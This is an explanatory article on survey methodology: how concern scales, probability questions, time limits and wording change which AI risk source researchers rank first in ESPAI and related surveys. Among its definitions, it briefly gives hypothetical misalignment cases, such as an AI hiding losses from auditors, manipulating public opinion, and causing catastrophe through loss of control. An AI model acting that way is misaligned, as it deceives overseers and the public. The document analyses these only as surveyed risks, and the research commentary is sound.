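# How question format and wording change which AI risk source ranks first in surveys

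## What it means for an AI risk source to rank first

In surveys on AI risk, people are asked which dangers from artificial intelligence (AI) worry them, or how likely they think those dangers are. Many surveyors ask the general public and some ask forecasters, but relatively few have asked researchers who publish on AI. One long-running survey of researchers is the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), which AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, started in 2016. Readers of such surveys often come away with a ranking of dangers. Which danger ranks first depends partly on whether the surveyors ask for a feeling or a number, whether they supply the possible answers, which other dangers they list, and how vividly they describe each one.

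The ranking is a record of respondents' opinions. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues), the paper on the 2023 round of ESPAI, warns that its respondents know AI research but may lack skill at forecasting, and that nobody should treat their answers as a reliable guide to the truth.

### Four risk sources

A risk source is a type of cause that could lead to harm from AI. Most survey questions on the subject cover four of these sources.

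Misuse is harm that people cause on purpose with the help of AI. For example, a terrorist group might use an AI system's advice to design a virus.

Misalignment is harm from an AI system that pursues goals its makers or users did not intend. Suppose a fund tells a system to raise reported profits, and the system does so by hiding losses from the auditors. Grace and colleagues described a version of this worry to their respondents by quoting the computer scientist Stuart Russell: "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want".

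Accident means unintended harm from error, failure or careless use. For example, a hospital's model misreads a scan, the doctor trusts it, and the patient gets the wrong drug. The harm comes from the model's mistake, not from the model pursuing the wrong goal.

Structural risk is the risk of harm from how AI changes power, incentives or institutions, with no single culprit or faulty system. For example, if machines took over nearly all paid work, most people could lose their bargaining power even if every machine worked as designed and no employer broke the law.

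Scenarios often combine these risk sources. Someone who knowingly releases a misaligned system commits misuse, and the damage comes through misalignment. Competition that leads companies to cut testing short is a structural risk, and it makes accidents more likely. In one of the eleven scenarios that Grace and colleagues listed in 2023, authoritarian rulers use AI to control their populations. Each act of surveillance is misuse, while the lasting shift of power is structural. In another, AI systems manipulate public opinion, and the scenario doesn't specify whether anyone told them to.

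Survey respondents seldom rank AI risk sources directly. They rate scenarios or write a sentence, and someone later assigns each scenario or sentence to a source, so the ranking depends partly on those assignments. For example, moving a scenario about authoritarian rulers from misuse to structural risk changes the totals even though the responses are the same.

Risk labels can also mislead. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026), from University College London (UCL), sorts free-text worries into about fifty categories. It describes "malicious use" as intentional use for harm, which is what "misuse" usually means. A separate "misuse" category covers incorrect or inappropriate use, so a good part of it belongs under accident, although its sample answer mentions a powerful tool "in the wrong hands", which suggests intentional harm. Anyone who compares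 the UCL figure for "misuse" with another survey's is probably comparing different things.

### Four meanings of "first"

At least four different findings could earn the headline that some source is the top AI risk:

- Most people rate it concerning. The surveyors offer a worded scale, say from "no concern" to "extreme concern", and count the people above some point on it.
- People judge it most probable. Each respondent gives the chance of a stated event as a number, and the surveyors compare averages.
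- People judge it worst in expectation, which means the chance of the event multiplied by the harm it would do.
- More people name it than name anything else when they answer in their own words, with no list in front of them.

The four kinds of question can each put a different risk source first, even within a single group of people. In this invented example, 100 respondents answer all four. For simplicity, they all agree on the harm figures, which are in arbitrary units.

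| Risk source | People who rate it a substantial or extreme concern | Average chance of a serious event | Harm if it happens | Chance × harm | People who name it first |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Misuse | 70 | 20% | 100 | 20 | **40** |
| Misalignment | 45 | 5% | 1,000 | **50** | 25 |
| Accident | 60 | **60%** | 10 | 6 | 10 |
| Structural risk | **80** | 40% | 40 | 16 | 25 |

Each source ranks first on one measure. Structural risk has the highest concern count because respondents can rate as many dangers "substantial" as they like, and 80 give it that rating. Only 25 would choose it if they could name just one. Accidents are frequent but mostly small, so they rank first on probability and last on expected harm. Misalignment worries the fewest people and is the least likely, yet it has the highest expected harm. That result depends on the harm figure. If the harm is 300 instead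 of 1,000, misalignment's expected harm drops to 15, below misuse and structural risk. It ties with misuse at 400. A planner would most like to have the ranking by expected harm, but it is also the easiest to change, because respondents have far less to go on when they estimate the size of an unprecedented disaster than when they say what worries them.

Respondents may rate a scenario as concerning because it seems likely, because it would be disastrous, or both, and Grace and colleagues say they cannot separate these reasons in their data. A ranking by concern therefore doesn't establish how respondents would rank the same scenarios by probability or by expected harm.

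Real respondents have produced something like the invented table. In late 2025, MIT FutureTech and the MIT AI Risk Initiative asked 272 experts to judge 24 risks in a Delphi study, in which participants give anonymous ratings, read each other's reasoning and revise. According to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*, weapons and cyberattacks led when the experts picked their top three concerns, with 26.8 per cent, ahead of the centralisation of power with 23.5 per cent. When the experts scored severity from one to five, both were in the group of worst risks, but IDM's list of that group opens with dangerous capabilities, which had tied for fourth place in the top-three vote. The order at the top shifted with the question, although the panel and the list of risks were the same. The lead in the vote was also small. If all 272 experts voted, the gap of 3.3 percentage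 points is about nine people, and nearly three quarters of the panel left weapons and cyberattacks out of their top three.

Researchers disagree about which of these questions surveys should ask. O'Donovan and colleagues object to asking for probabilities. They argue that asking researchers for the chance of human extinction treats them as if they had privileged access to the future and hides how varied and unsure their opinions are. This objection is fair against a single averaged number but weaker against probabilities in general, because a surveyor can publish the whole spread of answers, as Grace and colleagues do (the spread is wide). Open questions show what is on respondents' minds, but when a respondent doesn't mention a danger, the surveyor can't tell whether they think it is negligible or it just came second to mind.

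### The surveys

Most of the evidence on how researchers rank the risk sources comes from four surveys, two of which are rounds of ESPAI. AI Impacts ran the 2023 round in October 2023 and reported the next one in *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* (September 2026). The fieldwork for that later round took place in December 2024, according to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian business site Portfolio.

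The UCL team collected its answers in the summer of 2024 and published a first report on them, *Visions, values, voices*, in March 2025. Clarke, Carlier and Schuett ran the oldest and smallest of the four surveys in 2020, with specialists in AI safety and governance. They asked the specialists to suppose that AI had already caused an existential catastrophe, one that ends humanity or permanently ruins its prospects, and to say which scenario had probably led to it.

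| Survey | Who ran it | When people answered | Who was asked | Answers analysed | Form of the risk question |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ESPAI 2023 | Grace and colleagues, AI Impacts | October 5–24, 2023 | Authors at six leading AI conferences and journals | 2,778 (1,345 on the concern question) | Concern ratings for eleven listed scenarios; probability estimates for extremely bad outcomes |
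| ESPAI 2024 | AI Impacts | December 2024 | Authors who published at the same six venues in 2023 | 1,580 | Probability estimates for extinction or similarly severe loss of human power |
| UCL survey | O’Donovan and colleagues | June 20 – July 22, 2024 | Authors of AI papers on the preprint server arXiv, 2020 to early 2024 | 4,260 (3,718 on the open question) | Open question on the one thing that most worries the respondent; a list of negative impacts to tick |
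| 2020 scenario survey | Clarke, Carlier and Schuett | 2020 | 135 AI safety and governance researchers | 75 | Probabilities spread over five listed scenarios and "other", given that a catastrophe has happened |

The three surveys produced different rankings. In ESPAI 2023, the spread of false information gets the most concern. In the UCL open answers, malicious use leads by a small margin. In the 2020 survey, the listed scenarios come out close together, with no clear leader. All three surveys asked people who work on AI or on its risks, so either these groups hold different views, views changed between the surveys, or the questions caused some of the difference. Some of the difference may also be in the labels, since a deepfake made to swing an election is both false information and malicious use.

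The rankings in the table may be out of date, because the most recent responses are from December 2024. Portfolio reports that between the 2023 and 2024 rounds of ESPAI, about fourteen months apart, the year by which respondents gave a 50% chance of machines doing every task better and more cheaply than people moved from 2047 to 2042. That forecast is about timing and doesn't directly measure which danger respondents rank first, but such a large shift makes it unsafe to assume that their worries stayed the same.

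The Forecasting Research Institute's newer *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* collected probabilities from forecasters between May 19 and June 10, 2026, for outcomes such as financial losses from cybercrime and top-ten economies sliding into authoritarianism. For many of the questions, forecasters had to assume a particular pace of AI progress. Some of these outcomes could have several causes, so ranking risk sources from the probabilities would also require judging how much of the cybercrime or authoritarianism AI would cause.

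### Split-ballot tests

To find out whether the question's format or wording affected the ranking, surveyors need a split-ballot test, in which they randomly divide one sample and give each part a different version of the question. Random assignment should give the parts about the same mix of opinions and backgrounds, and all the parts answer in the same weeks. If the results differ by more than chance would explain, the difference between the versions caused it. With 500 people in each part, chance alone seldom produces a gap of more than about six percentage points.

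ESPAI 2023 contains several tests of question wording. In the best known, half the respondents estimated the number of years until machines would have a 10, 50 and 90 per cent chance of outperforming people at every task. The other half were given fixed periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years, and estimated the chance for each. Logically, both formats should produce the same probability curve. Yet the chance reached 50 per cent after 17 years for respondents given fixed probabilities and after 34 years for those given fixed periods.

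Wording does not always have such a large effect. Respondents also said how much society should prioritise AI safety research, after reading some examples of it. One version gave four examples, and the other added a fifth, on bias in AI models. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in the preprint of the same paper, found no significant difference between the versions among the 1,329 people who answered (p = 0.564) and merged the two. The earlier change of format, which doubled an answer, shows that format can affect how these respondents answer. But neither test covered the order of the risk sources, so neither shows that format changed that ranking.

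A comparison between two separate surveys is much weaker evidence, because the surveys can differ in many ways besides wording. The concern ratings from ESPAI 2023 and the open answers from UCL are an example. Grace and colleagues supplied eleven scenarios and asked about the next thirty years, while O'Donovan and colleagues supplied no scenarios and set no period. ESPAI's respondents had published at six selective venues, whereas UCL's had posted papers on a preprint server and included social scientists who study AI. The surveys were also eight months apart. In the AI Impacts *FAQ*, Katja Grace, who leads the organization, judges the UCL method worse in most relevant ways, mainly because of how the team chose its respondents and how many of them replied. She is defending her own survey, but if she is even partly right, these differences in sampling and response may also contribute to the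 gap between the two rankings.

The UCL data allow a better comparison than this, though a split ballot would be better still. The researchers who wrote down their one worry also ticked negative impacts on a ready-made list, where the top three were disinformation, the use of data without consent and cybercrime. Differences in population or date can't explain why the two rankings differ, because the same people answered both questions in the same month. But the list covered negative effects on people's lives, which is a broader subject than a researcher's greatest worry, and respondents could tick several items but give only one worry. Everyone also saw both questions, so whichever came first may have influenced answers to the other.

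## Asking how concerned people are

The simplest way to find out which AI dangers worry people is to name each one and ask how much it worries them. In ESPAI 2023, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025) asked 1,345 AI researchers how much concern each of eleven scenarios deserved over the next thirty years. Respondents could choose "no concern", "a little concern", "substantial concern" or "extreme concern". They could also say that they didn't understand a scenario, or add one of their own under "other".

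The 1,345 are about half of all respondents, because AI Impacts gave most questions to a random part of the sample to keep the survey short. The concern question was new in 2023, so there are no earlier ratings to compare with. According to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), the team tested its new questions before the survey in several rounds of interviews, mostly with computer science graduate students.

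### The eleven scenarios

The table lists the scenarios in the order of the paper's chart, which runs "from most to least extreme concern". Assigning each scenario to a risk source is a matter of judgement, and some scenarios fit two sources.

| Scenario (shortened) | Risk source | Place by "extreme" | "Substantial" or "extreme" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI makes it easy to spread false information | Misuse | 1 | 86% |
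| AI systems manipulate public opinion on a large scale | Misuse or misalignment | 2 | 79% |
| Authoritarian rulers use AI to control their people | Misuse and structural | 3 | 73% |
| AI worsens economic inequality | Structural | 4 | 71% |
| AI lets dangerous groups make powerful tools | Misuse | 5 | 73% |
| Biased AI makes unjust situations worse | Accident | 6 | Over 30% |
| A powerful system with badly set goals causes a catastrophe | Misalignment | 7 | Over 30% |
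| People spend less time with each other | Structural | 8 | Over 30% |
| Near-full automation leaves most people economically powerless | Structural | 9 | 47% |
| Systems with the wrong goals reduce the role of people in decisions | Misalignment | 10 | Over 30% |
| Near-full automation makes it hard to find meaning in life | Structural | 11 | Over 30% |

Grace and colleagues print exact shares for the top five scenarios, and they also give the 47% in a comparison with opinion polls. The other five appear only as bars in the chart, all above 30%. The team reports in the preprint that six scenarios passed half, so exactly one of these five did. The team has published the anonymised answers, so anyone can calculate the missing shares.

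Misuse ranks high in this table and misalignment ranks low, with the two scenarios that are clearly about misalignment in seventh and tenth place. Structural risk scenarios range from fourth place to last, so it is hard to say where structural risk as a whole ranks.

The share for the "other" option is misleading because few people rated it, and people who type in a danger are mostly people who worry about it. Of the 115 people who added a danger of their own, 75% rated it a substantial or extreme concern, which would put "other" third in the table. But that is only about 86 people, or 6% of the 1,345 respondents. The "I don't understand" answers matter much less. Grace and colleagues excluded between 2 and 22 of them per scenario, at most 1.6% of respondents. Excluding them could change the order of the scenarios at 73%, 73% and 71%, but not much else.

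### Likely, disastrous or both

A high concern rating can reflect likelihood, severity or both, so which source ranks first can depend on how respondents interpret the word "concern".

| Risk source (invented) | Chance | Harm if it happens | Chance × harm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | **30%** | 1 | 0.3 |
| B | 3% | 100 | **3** |

A is ten times as likely as B, while B has ten times the expected harm. Suppose that 100 respondents agree on every number in the table. Sixty take "concern" to be about likelihood, so they rate only A an extreme concern. The other forty think about expected harm and rate only B an extreme concern. A wins by 60 to 40, and a journalist could report that experts see A as the greater danger, although all 100 agree that B has the higher expected harm. If eleven of the sixty switched to the other reading, B would win by 51 to 49, even though nobody had changed their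 view of A or B.

Polls about jobs show the same problem with real respondents. Grace and colleagues compare their 47% for the scenario in which automation leaves most people economically powerless with two polls of the American public. In a YouGov poll, 50% were concerned about the "replacement of jobs", and in a Harvard CAPS/Harris poll, 68% were concerned about "mass unemployment". Grace and colleagues suggest that the more extreme a scenario is, the less likely people find it, which could explain part of the difference. But mass unemployment sounds more extreme than the replacement of jobs, and it got the higher figure. This isn't surprising if concern mixes likelihood with harm. A more extreme version of a danger is less likely and more harmful, so its rating could go either way. (The polls also had different respondents and answer scales, so this comparison can't settle the matter.)

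The concern ratings in ESPAI 2023 conflict less with the extinction probabilities than they seem to. Depending on the wording, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as human extinction, yet false information and the manipulation of opinion ranked highest for concern. The blogger thezvi, in *AI Impacts Survey*, saw an apparent contradiction here, because thezvi would call anything with such a chance an extreme concern. But more than 30% of respondents gave each misalignment scenario one of the two higher ratings, and these could largely be the same people who gave the high probabilities. The concern question also covered only thirty years, while most of the extinction questions had no time limit. And respondents could rate as many scenarios "extreme" as they liked, so someone terrified of extinction could give deepfakes the same rating.

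### Where to cut the scale

To rank risks from answers on a worded scale, researchers must first decide how to count the answers. Grace and colleagues add "substantial" and "extreme" concern together in their text but order their chart by "extreme" concern alone, so the paper contains two rankings.

False information and the manipulation of opinion rank first and second whether we count only "extreme" answers or "substantial or extreme" ones. By "extreme" alone, authoritarian rulers are third, inequality is fourth and dangerous groups are fifth. By "substantial or extreme", dangerous groups tie with authoritarian rulers for third and inequality drops to fifth, so dangerous groups must have received more "substantial" answers than inequality did. Depending on the measure, a journalist could correctly report that researchers worry more about inequality than about terrorists with engineered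 viruses, or the opposite. The two-point gap between inequality and dangerous groups is also small enough that chance could account for it.

No misalignment scenario is in the top five by either count. That result doesn't depend on the cut point, though it may well depend on other things, such as the time limit and the wording of the scenarios.

Another way to count is to give each answer a score, such as 0 for "no concern" up to 3 for "extreme concern", and compare averages. This uses all the answers, but someone has to choose the scores. Here are two invented scenarios with 100 respondents each:

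| | No concern | A little | Substantial | Extreme | Substantial or extreme | Mean, scores 0, 1, 2, 3 | Mean, scores 0, 1, 2, 6 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| P | 30 | 10 | 20 | **40** | 60 | 1.70 | **2.90** |
| Q | 2 | 28 | 45 | 25 | **70** | **1.93** | 2.68 |

People are divided over P, while nearly everyone is somewhat worried about Q. More people answer "extreme" for P, but more answer either "substantial" or "extreme" for Q. Q also has the higher mean if the answers are scored at even intervals, but P does if "extreme" counts three times as much as "substantial". The scale's wording doesn't establish which spacing is right. Respondents may or may not feel that the step from "substantial" to "extreme" is much larger than the step from "a little" to "substantial".

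Some rankings stay the same whatever scores are given to the answers, as long as more concern gets a higher score. With scores of 0, 1, 2 and 3, a scenario's mean is the sum of three shares: people with any concern, people with at least substantial concern, and people with extreme concern. For P, that is 0.70 + 0.60 + 0.40 = 1.70. Other scores only change the weight of each share, so a scenario that is ahead of another on all three shares always has the higher mean.

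False information nearly passes this test. It leads manipulation of opinion on extreme concern, and leads by seven points on "substantial or extreme" concern. With evenly spaced scores, manipulation could only take first place if the share of people with no concern were more than seven points higher for false information. Only 14% of respondents rated false information below "substantial", so more than half of that group would have to have chosen "no concern" over "a little concern". That is possible but would be odd for the scenario that leads on both other counts. The order of third, fourth and fifth place is less certain. Dangerous groups and inequality each lead on one count, so their order by mean score depends on the individual answers and on the spacing.

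The scale also lacks a middle answer, so someone with moderate concern has to round it up to "substantial" or down to "a little". If "moderate concern" had been a fifth answer, some people would presumably have chosen it instead of "substantial", and the 86% for false information would have been lower. The percentages are therefore not directly comparable with those from a five-step scale.

### What the thirty-year limit does

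The ESPAI question covered the thirty years to 2053, so a danger that respondents expect after that date should get a lower rating, however bad it would be.

This probably affected the two automation scenarios, which came ninth and last. Grace and colleagues also asked when machines would be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. The combined forecast was a 10% chance by 2037 and a 50% chance only by 2116. A respondent who expects near-full automation around 2100 could think it would ruin most workers and still answer "a little concern", because the question only covers the years to 2053. When Grace and colleagues asked about tasks instead of occupations, the forecast reached 50% by 2047, within the limit. Going by that forecast, the limit should have lowered concern about the misalignment scenarios less, since those require very capable systems but not the end of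 paid work. This argument is rough because different people answered the two forecasting questions, the scenarios describe "near-full" rather than full automation, and each forecast averages over people who disagree by decades.

Lengthening a question's time limit can reverse the ranking of two risk sources even when nobody's beliefs change. In an invented example, source X has a 20% chance of happening within thirty years and a 25% chance within a hundred, with a harm of 10. Source Y has a 4% chance within thirty years and a 40% chance within a hundred, with a harm of 20. The expected harm over thirty years is 2 for X and 0.8 for Y. Over a hundred years, it is 2.5 for X and 8 for Y. X would therefore rank first in a survey with a thirty-year limit, but Y would rank first if the limit were a hundred years.

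The time limit is also ambiguous. When asked how much concern something deserves "in the next thirty years", one respondent may consider only harm that occurs by 2053, while another may consider how much attention society should give during those years to harm that occurs later. These two readings lead to very different answers for climate change or pensions, and could do so for AI.

In the December 2024 round, according to Portfolio, the forecast 50% date for the automation of all occupations was 2098, eighteen years earlier than in 2023 but still well outside a thirty-year limit. The headline results Portfolio reports for that round cover timing and extinction, so they don't show whether the order of the eleven scenarios held. A later ranking would be comparable if it used the same scenarios, the same four answers and the same number of years.

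### Why people worry about things they find unlikely

Even respondents with a clear view of a risk's likelihood and harm may report a level of worry that matches neither. In *Risk as Feelings*, Loewenstein, Weber, Hsee and Welch (2001) reviewed earlier research and argued that people both think about how likely and how bad a risk is and react to it emotionally. The emotional reaction depends on how vividly they can picture the outcome and how soon it would happen, but only weakly on its probability. When the two responses differ, the emotional one often determines what people do.

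In *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks*, Rottenstreich and Hsee (2001) report a small experiment showing that people can respond only weakly to probability. They asked people how much they would pay to avoid a possible loss of $20. The typical answer was $1 when the chance of the loss was 1%, and $18 when it was 99%. For a painful electric shock, the typical answers were $7 and $10, so the amount less than doubled when the shock became 99 times as likely. If concern about AI works like fear of a shock, people will rate a frightening scenario highly as soon as they consider it possible.

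*Perception of Risk* (Paul Slovic, 1987) describes studies in which people rated hazards such as nuclear power, pesticides and motor vehicles on a range of qualities. Several of those qualities were correlated, and Slovic grouped them under the name "dread". A dreaded hazard feels uncontrollable, could kill many people at once, and puts its risks on people who don't get the benefits. Members of the public saw a hazard as riskier the more dread it inspired, while experts' ratings followed expected annual deaths much more closely. Members of the League of Women Voters ranked nuclear power as the riskiest of thirty hazards, and experts ranked it twentieth.

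The ESPAI ranking doesn't seem to reflect what researchers dread most. An engineered virus and a catastrophe caused by a powerful AI system are the most dreadful items on the list, in Slovic's sense, but both rank below false information and the manipulation of opinion. Closeness in time fits the results better, because by October 2023 people had already seen deepfakes but not an AI-designed plague. Likelihood fits just as well, and the survey can't distinguish between the two explanations.

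There are also reasons to doubt that these findings carry over to AI researchers. The ESPAI question was about how much concern a scenario deserves, which invites a judgement more than a report of a feeling. The respondents were also experts, and in Slovic's studies experts' risk ratings depended less on dread than the public's did. But experts on motor vehicles can look up how many people died last year, while AI researchers have no such figure for a catastrophe caused by badly set goals, so their ratings may depend more on feeling. Misleading deepfakes, the researchers' top concern, were also the most common concern in the YouGov poll, at 85%.

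### Ratings and forced rankings

The average ESPAI respondent rated between six and seven of the eleven scenarios a "substantial" or "extreme" concern, based on the published shares and the known limits for scenarios whose shares weren't published. So the 86% for false information doesn't mean that 86% consider it the main danger, or even one of the top three.

The alternative is a forced ranking, in which respondents put the items in order or pick a few of them. Changing the format can reverse the result. Suppose a survey asks 100 people about two dangers, A and B. Sixty rate both as extreme concerns but would choose A if they had to pick one. The other forty rate B an extreme concern and A only a little concern. In the ratings, B gets 100 "extreme" answers and A gets 60. In the forced choice, A wins by 60 to 40. The ratings don't show the majority's preference for A because those sixty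 people couldn't rate it higher than "extreme".

Giving every item the same high score is a common habit with a milder effect. Some respondents do it because they are worried about everything, and others because it is the quickest way through a long list. Their answers make all the dangers look serious and nearly equal, but can't by themselves put the wrong one first. Suppose 60 careful respondents rate two dangers, and 36 (60%) are highly concerned about one and 18 (30%) about the other. If 40 more people rate both dangers highly without much thought, the shares become 76% and 58%, and the gap shrinks from 30 points to 18.

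Alwin and Krosnick (1985), in *The Measurement of Values in Surveys*, compared the formats in a split-ballot test in the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American adults. Some respondents rated each quality on a list of desirable qualities in a child, such as honesty and obedience, and others picked the most and least important ones. Overall, the two formats put the qualities in a similar order, which is reassuring for anyone who only wants that order. The formats differed more in how the qualities related to each other, for example in whether people who valued obedience placed less value on independence. Ranking almost forces this kind of trade-off, since one item can only move up if another moves down. The similarity in overall order may not hold for AI risks, because people have settled opinions about what children should be like but may not have them about AI scenarios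 they are reading for the first time.

In ESPAI 2023, misalignment looked like a priority for the field when considered alone, but average when compared with other AI problems. AI Impacts showed respondents Russell's argument about systems that do exactly what people ask for, and 54% said it pointed to a problem that was very important or among the most important in the field. AI Impacts then asked how valuable it was to work on this problem today, compared with other problems in AI, and 31% said more valuable, 30% said less valuable and 39% said about the same. Part of the difference must come from asking about the value of working on the problem today instead of its importance, since a problem can be important and still not be worth working on yet.

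*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports on the Delphi study of 272 experts, which used both formats. Overreliance on AI and its unsafe use ranked eighth among 24 risks when experts picked their top three concerns, but twentieth when they rated severity. The paper suggests that risks outside an expert's own field may come to mind more easily, or that the experts may care about things the severity scale leaves out. Besides the format, the question changed from concern to severity. The people answering about each risk also changed, because all the experts could pick from all 24 risks but rated severity only for those in their own area of expertise.

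Percentages from the two formats are also on different scales. Disinformation was among the top three concerns of 22.1% of the Delphi experts, while 86% of ESPAI's respondents rated false information a substantial or extreme concern. If everyone picks three risks out of 24, the average risk is picked by 12.5% of respondents, so 22.1% is well above average. In ESPAI, roughly 60% rated the average scenario a substantial or extreme concern. The lower Delphi figure therefore doesn't show that experts had stopped worrying about disinformation by late 2025.

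### When to ask for a concern rating

Concern ratings are useful for finding out how widespread a worry is. A government that plans rules on deepfakes may want to know whether most researchers take the problem seriously. It can learn this better from the 86% figure than from a ranking, which always has a first place even if nobody cares much about any of the items. Ratings also suit repeated surveys, because the rating of one danger can rise without forcing another down. People can answer them quickly, even if they have no idea how to choose between a 1% and a 0.1% chance.

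Concern ratings are a poor basis for dividing a budget between dangers. That requires at least a rough idea of how likely each danger is and how much harm it would do, and a rating mixes the two in unknown proportions. A simple improvement is to follow each "extreme" answer by asking whether the respondent chose it mainly because the scenario is likely, because it would do great harm, or both. ESPAI could then have shown whether false information ranks first because researchers think it is nearly certain or because they think it would be a disaster. A surveyor who also needs a clear first place can ask respondents at the end to choose the one scenario that concerns them most. Published results should give the share for every answer to every scenario, so that readers can change which answers count as concerned and see how the ranking changes.

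## Asking for a probability

A surveyor can ask for the probability of an event as a number to measure how likely people think it is, separately from how bad it would be. Numbers also seem easier to compare than words, since 10% is twice 5% no matter who answers. But most people have to work out a probability of human extinction as they read the question, so the wording can influence their answer.

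### The three extinction questions

In ESPAI 2023, AI Impacts randomly gave each respondent one of three questions about extinction. All three opened with "What probability do you put on" and included the phrase "causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Only the cause and the time limit differed:

- In the general question, the cause was "future AI advances".
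- In the loss-of-control question, it was "human inability to control future advanced AI systems".
- The hundred-year question repeated the general one and added "within the next 100 years" at the end.

The averages below come from the preprint by Grace and colleagues, and the shares in the last column come from the journal version (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025).

| Question | 2022: answers | 2022: median | 2022: mean | 2023: answers | 2023: median | 2023: mean | 2023: gave 10% or more |
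| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| General | 149 | 5% | 15.7% | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| Loss of control | 162 | 10% | 20.5% | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| Hundred-year | Not asked | – | – | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |

The means are far above the medians because a minority of respondents gave very high numbers.

For the December 2024 round, Portfolio reports a median of 10% and a mean of 18.3% on the general question. The three versions together drew 1,489 answers with a mean of 18.2%. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, a Czech press report, gives the combined median as 10%. The answers were as spread out as before. Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* reports that a quarter of them were at or below 1% and another quarter at or above 25%.

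A combined mean can hide differences between the versions. In 2023, the combined mean would have been 16.6%, close to the 16.2% for the general question, because the high loss-of-control answers and the low hundred-year answers nearly cancelled out. So the 18.2% doesn't show whether answers to the loss-of-control version were again higher than answers to the general question.

### A part that seems likelier than the whole

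In both 2022 and 2023, respondents gave a higher probability to human extinction from losing control of AI than to human extinction from AI advances in general. The first event is one case of the second, so it can't be more probable. AI advances could also cause extinction without any loss of control, for instance if a terrorist group released a virus designed by an obedient AI system.

Chance could explain some of this, because different people answered each question. The standard error measures how far an average is likely to be off because of who happened to be in the sample. It equals the standard deviation of the answers divided by the square root of the number of answers. In 2023, it was 23 / √1,321 = 0.63 percentage points for the general question and 26 / √661 = 1.01 for the loss-of-control question, so the standard error of the difference is √(0.63² + 1.01²) = 1.19. The means differ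 by 3.2 points, or about 2.7 standard errors. If the wording had no effect, chance would produce a gap that large in fewer than one in a hundred surveys.

The gap in 2022 was 4.8 points, but with so few answers that is only about 1.8 standard errors, which is weak evidence on its own. It is in the same direction as the 2023 gap, though, which makes it less likely that the 2023 result was due to chance.

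The medians make the contradiction look worse than it is. Going by them, respondents thought extinction through loss of control twice as likely as extinction through AI in general. But people tend to answer such questions in round numbers, and few choose 7% or 8%. On the general question, 47% of respondents gave 10% or more, so the middle respondent fell just short of 10% and the median was 5%. On the loss-of-control question, 51% gave 10% or more, and the median was 10%. A shift of about four people in a hundred was enough to double it. (That shift is only about 1.7 standard errors.)

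The same thing happened between 2023 and 2024. The median on the general question doubled from 5% to 10%, while the mean rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%. Across all three versions of the question, the share of respondents who gave 10% or more rose from about 47% to 51%. A headline saying that researchers had doubled their estimate would be accurate for the median but would overstate how much their answers changed overall.

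Most of the gap in the 2023 means comes from the more worried respondents. The middle half of the answers spanned 19 percentage points on the general question and 29 on the loss-of-control question. Given the medians, the top quarter of answers must have started no higher than 24% on the general question and at least at 29% on the loss-of-control question.

In the AI Impacts FAQ, Grace relies on the overlap between the questions. She argues that if some respondents put the risk within a century at 5% or more, and others say the same of the risk from loss of control, then the group as a whole must put the total risk at 5% or more. The logic is sound, but the median answer for loss of control was 10%, so by the same reasoning the median for the total risk should be at least 10%. Respondents asked about the total risk gave a median of 5%.

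### Why subtraction doesn't give the share for misuse

Subtracting the 2023 mean answers to the two questions doesn't give a valid comparison of misalignment with misuse. The probability of extinction from any AI cause, minus the probability of extinction through loss of control, should equal the probability of extinction from all other AI causes, including misuse. But the means give 16.2% − 19.4% = −3.2%, and a probability can't be negative.

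A positive remainder would not have been a reliable estimate of misuse risk either. It would have included accidents and structural risk as well as misuse. It would also have left out some misuse, because respondents could reasonably count the deliberate release of a system that nobody can control as loss of control.

A worse problem arises if naming a cause raises people's answers. In this invented example, respondents believe the total risk is 16%, with 9% from loss of control and 7% from misuse. They report the total accurately but overstate by half any single cause that a surveyor names.

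| | Loss of control | Misuse |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What respondents believe | **9%** | 7% |
| Surveyor names loss of control and subtracts it from 16% | **13.5%** | 2.5% |
| Surveyor names misuse and subtracts it from 16% | 5.5% | **10.5%** |

The cause that a surveyor names in the question ranks first. One of AI Impacts' extinction questions named loss of control, but none named misuse, so the extinction results can't be used to rank the two.

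### Why naming a cause can raise the answer

Psychologists knew long before these surveys that adding detail to an event can make it seem more probable. In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, Tversky and Kahneman (1983) asked some students for the probability of a flood somewhere in North America the next year that would drown more than 1,000 people. They asked other students for the probability of an earthquake in California causing such a flood. The typical estimate was 2.2% for a flood from any cause and 3.1% for one caused by an earthquake. Tversky and Kahneman called the mistake of judging two things together as more probable than one of them alone the conjunction fallacy. Mentioning the earthquake makes the disaster easier to imagine, but it also rules out every flood with another cause. They found the same mistake among professional forecasters, so expertise in prediction doesn't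 prevent it.

Tversky and Koehler (1994) offered a more general explanation in *Support Theory*. They proposed that people judge the probability of a description, and that two descriptions of the same event can therefore get different answers. Each description brings to mind a certain amount of evidence, which they called its support, and the judged probability is

support for the event / (support for the event + support for the alternative).

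Spelling out the parts of a broad description, which Tversky and Koehler called "unpacking", usually brings more to mind than the description alone. In one of their experiments, students estimated on average that 58% of deaths in the United States have natural causes. Other students gave 22% for heart disease, 18% for cancer and 33% for all other natural causes, a total of 73%.

Suppose that "AI causes human extinction" has a support of 1 and the alternative has a support of 5. The judged probability is 1 / 6, or about 17%. If the surveyor spells out misuse, loss of control and accident, and these have supports of 0.6, 0.6 and 0.3, the total support is 1.5. The judged probability then rises to 1.5 / 6.5, or about 23%, even though the respondent has learned nothing new about AI.

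The ESPAI gap resembles the flood experiment more than the one on causes of death. In the experiment on deaths, the parts added up to more than the whole, but no single part exceeded it, as one did in ESPAI. Respondents may find "future AI advances" too vague to picture as a cause of extinction, while "human inability to control" AI fits a story many already know.

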